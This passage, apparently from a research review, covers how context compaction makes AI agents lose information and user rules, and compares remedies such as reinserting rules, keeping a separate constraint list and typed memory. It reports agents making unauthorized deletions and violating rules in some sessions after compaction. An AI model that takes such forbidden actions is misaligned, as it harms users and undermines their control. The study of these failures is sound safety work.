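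A summary can be much shorter than the history it replaces only if most possible questions about that history will never come up, which depends on what the summary is for. Tirmazi and colleagues tested a case where any of the possible questions might come up. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses to compact and told it that it would later be asked only whether a given address was on the list. Its error rate was between 50% and 56%, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it kept the full list.

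The summaries averaged about one bit per address, and at that length even an ideal method would be wrong about a quarter of the time. They mostly described the kinds of address on the list, which is sensible in a summary for a person but useless for answering these questions.

### Keeping instructions outside the summary

Since rules are easy to lose and hard to recover, several of the studies tried to protect them:

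| Remedy | What the study measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rule after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with unauthorized deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Ask the summarizer to keep all constraints (Wang and colleagues) | Constraints retained in chat, two models | 1.3% and 3.3% | 24.8% and 37.6% |
| Keep a separate list of constraints (Wang and colleagues) | Constraints retained, three settings | 1% to 12% | 90% to 95% |
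| Reinsert the exact rule after every compaction (Chen) | Sessions with a violation | 30% | 0% |

For the separate list, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and records any instruction meant to last. The agent adds the list to the end of every summary. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test probably favors this method, because its constraints explicitly applied for the rest of the session, which made them easy for the small model to identify. An instruction with no stated duration, such as "Leave the billing code alone", would be harder to classify. The small model also only adds to the list, so a constraint that the user later withdraws could stay on it.

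Chen's method assumes that someone has already identified the rules. In the same study, rules placed in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many agents never compact, showed no loss. A company can put its permanent policies there, but that doesn't help with instructions a user gives halfway through a task.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' system sorts everything in the agent's memory by type. It keeps rules and procedures in full, shortens facts and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. It preserved 96% of safety rules over five rounds, though on different collections from the one that produced the 10% figure. If the rules and procedures alone exceed the budget, the system reports that it can't compact safely.

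*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that a memory that keeps the originals can recover a dropped detail, while errors in repeated summaries build up. But when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model's task scores clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the file helped agents follow rules.

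The methods that worked best deliver the rule without waiting for the agent to look for it. Rules are also short. Chen's rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of the input in a typical deployment, so protecting them reduces focus very little.
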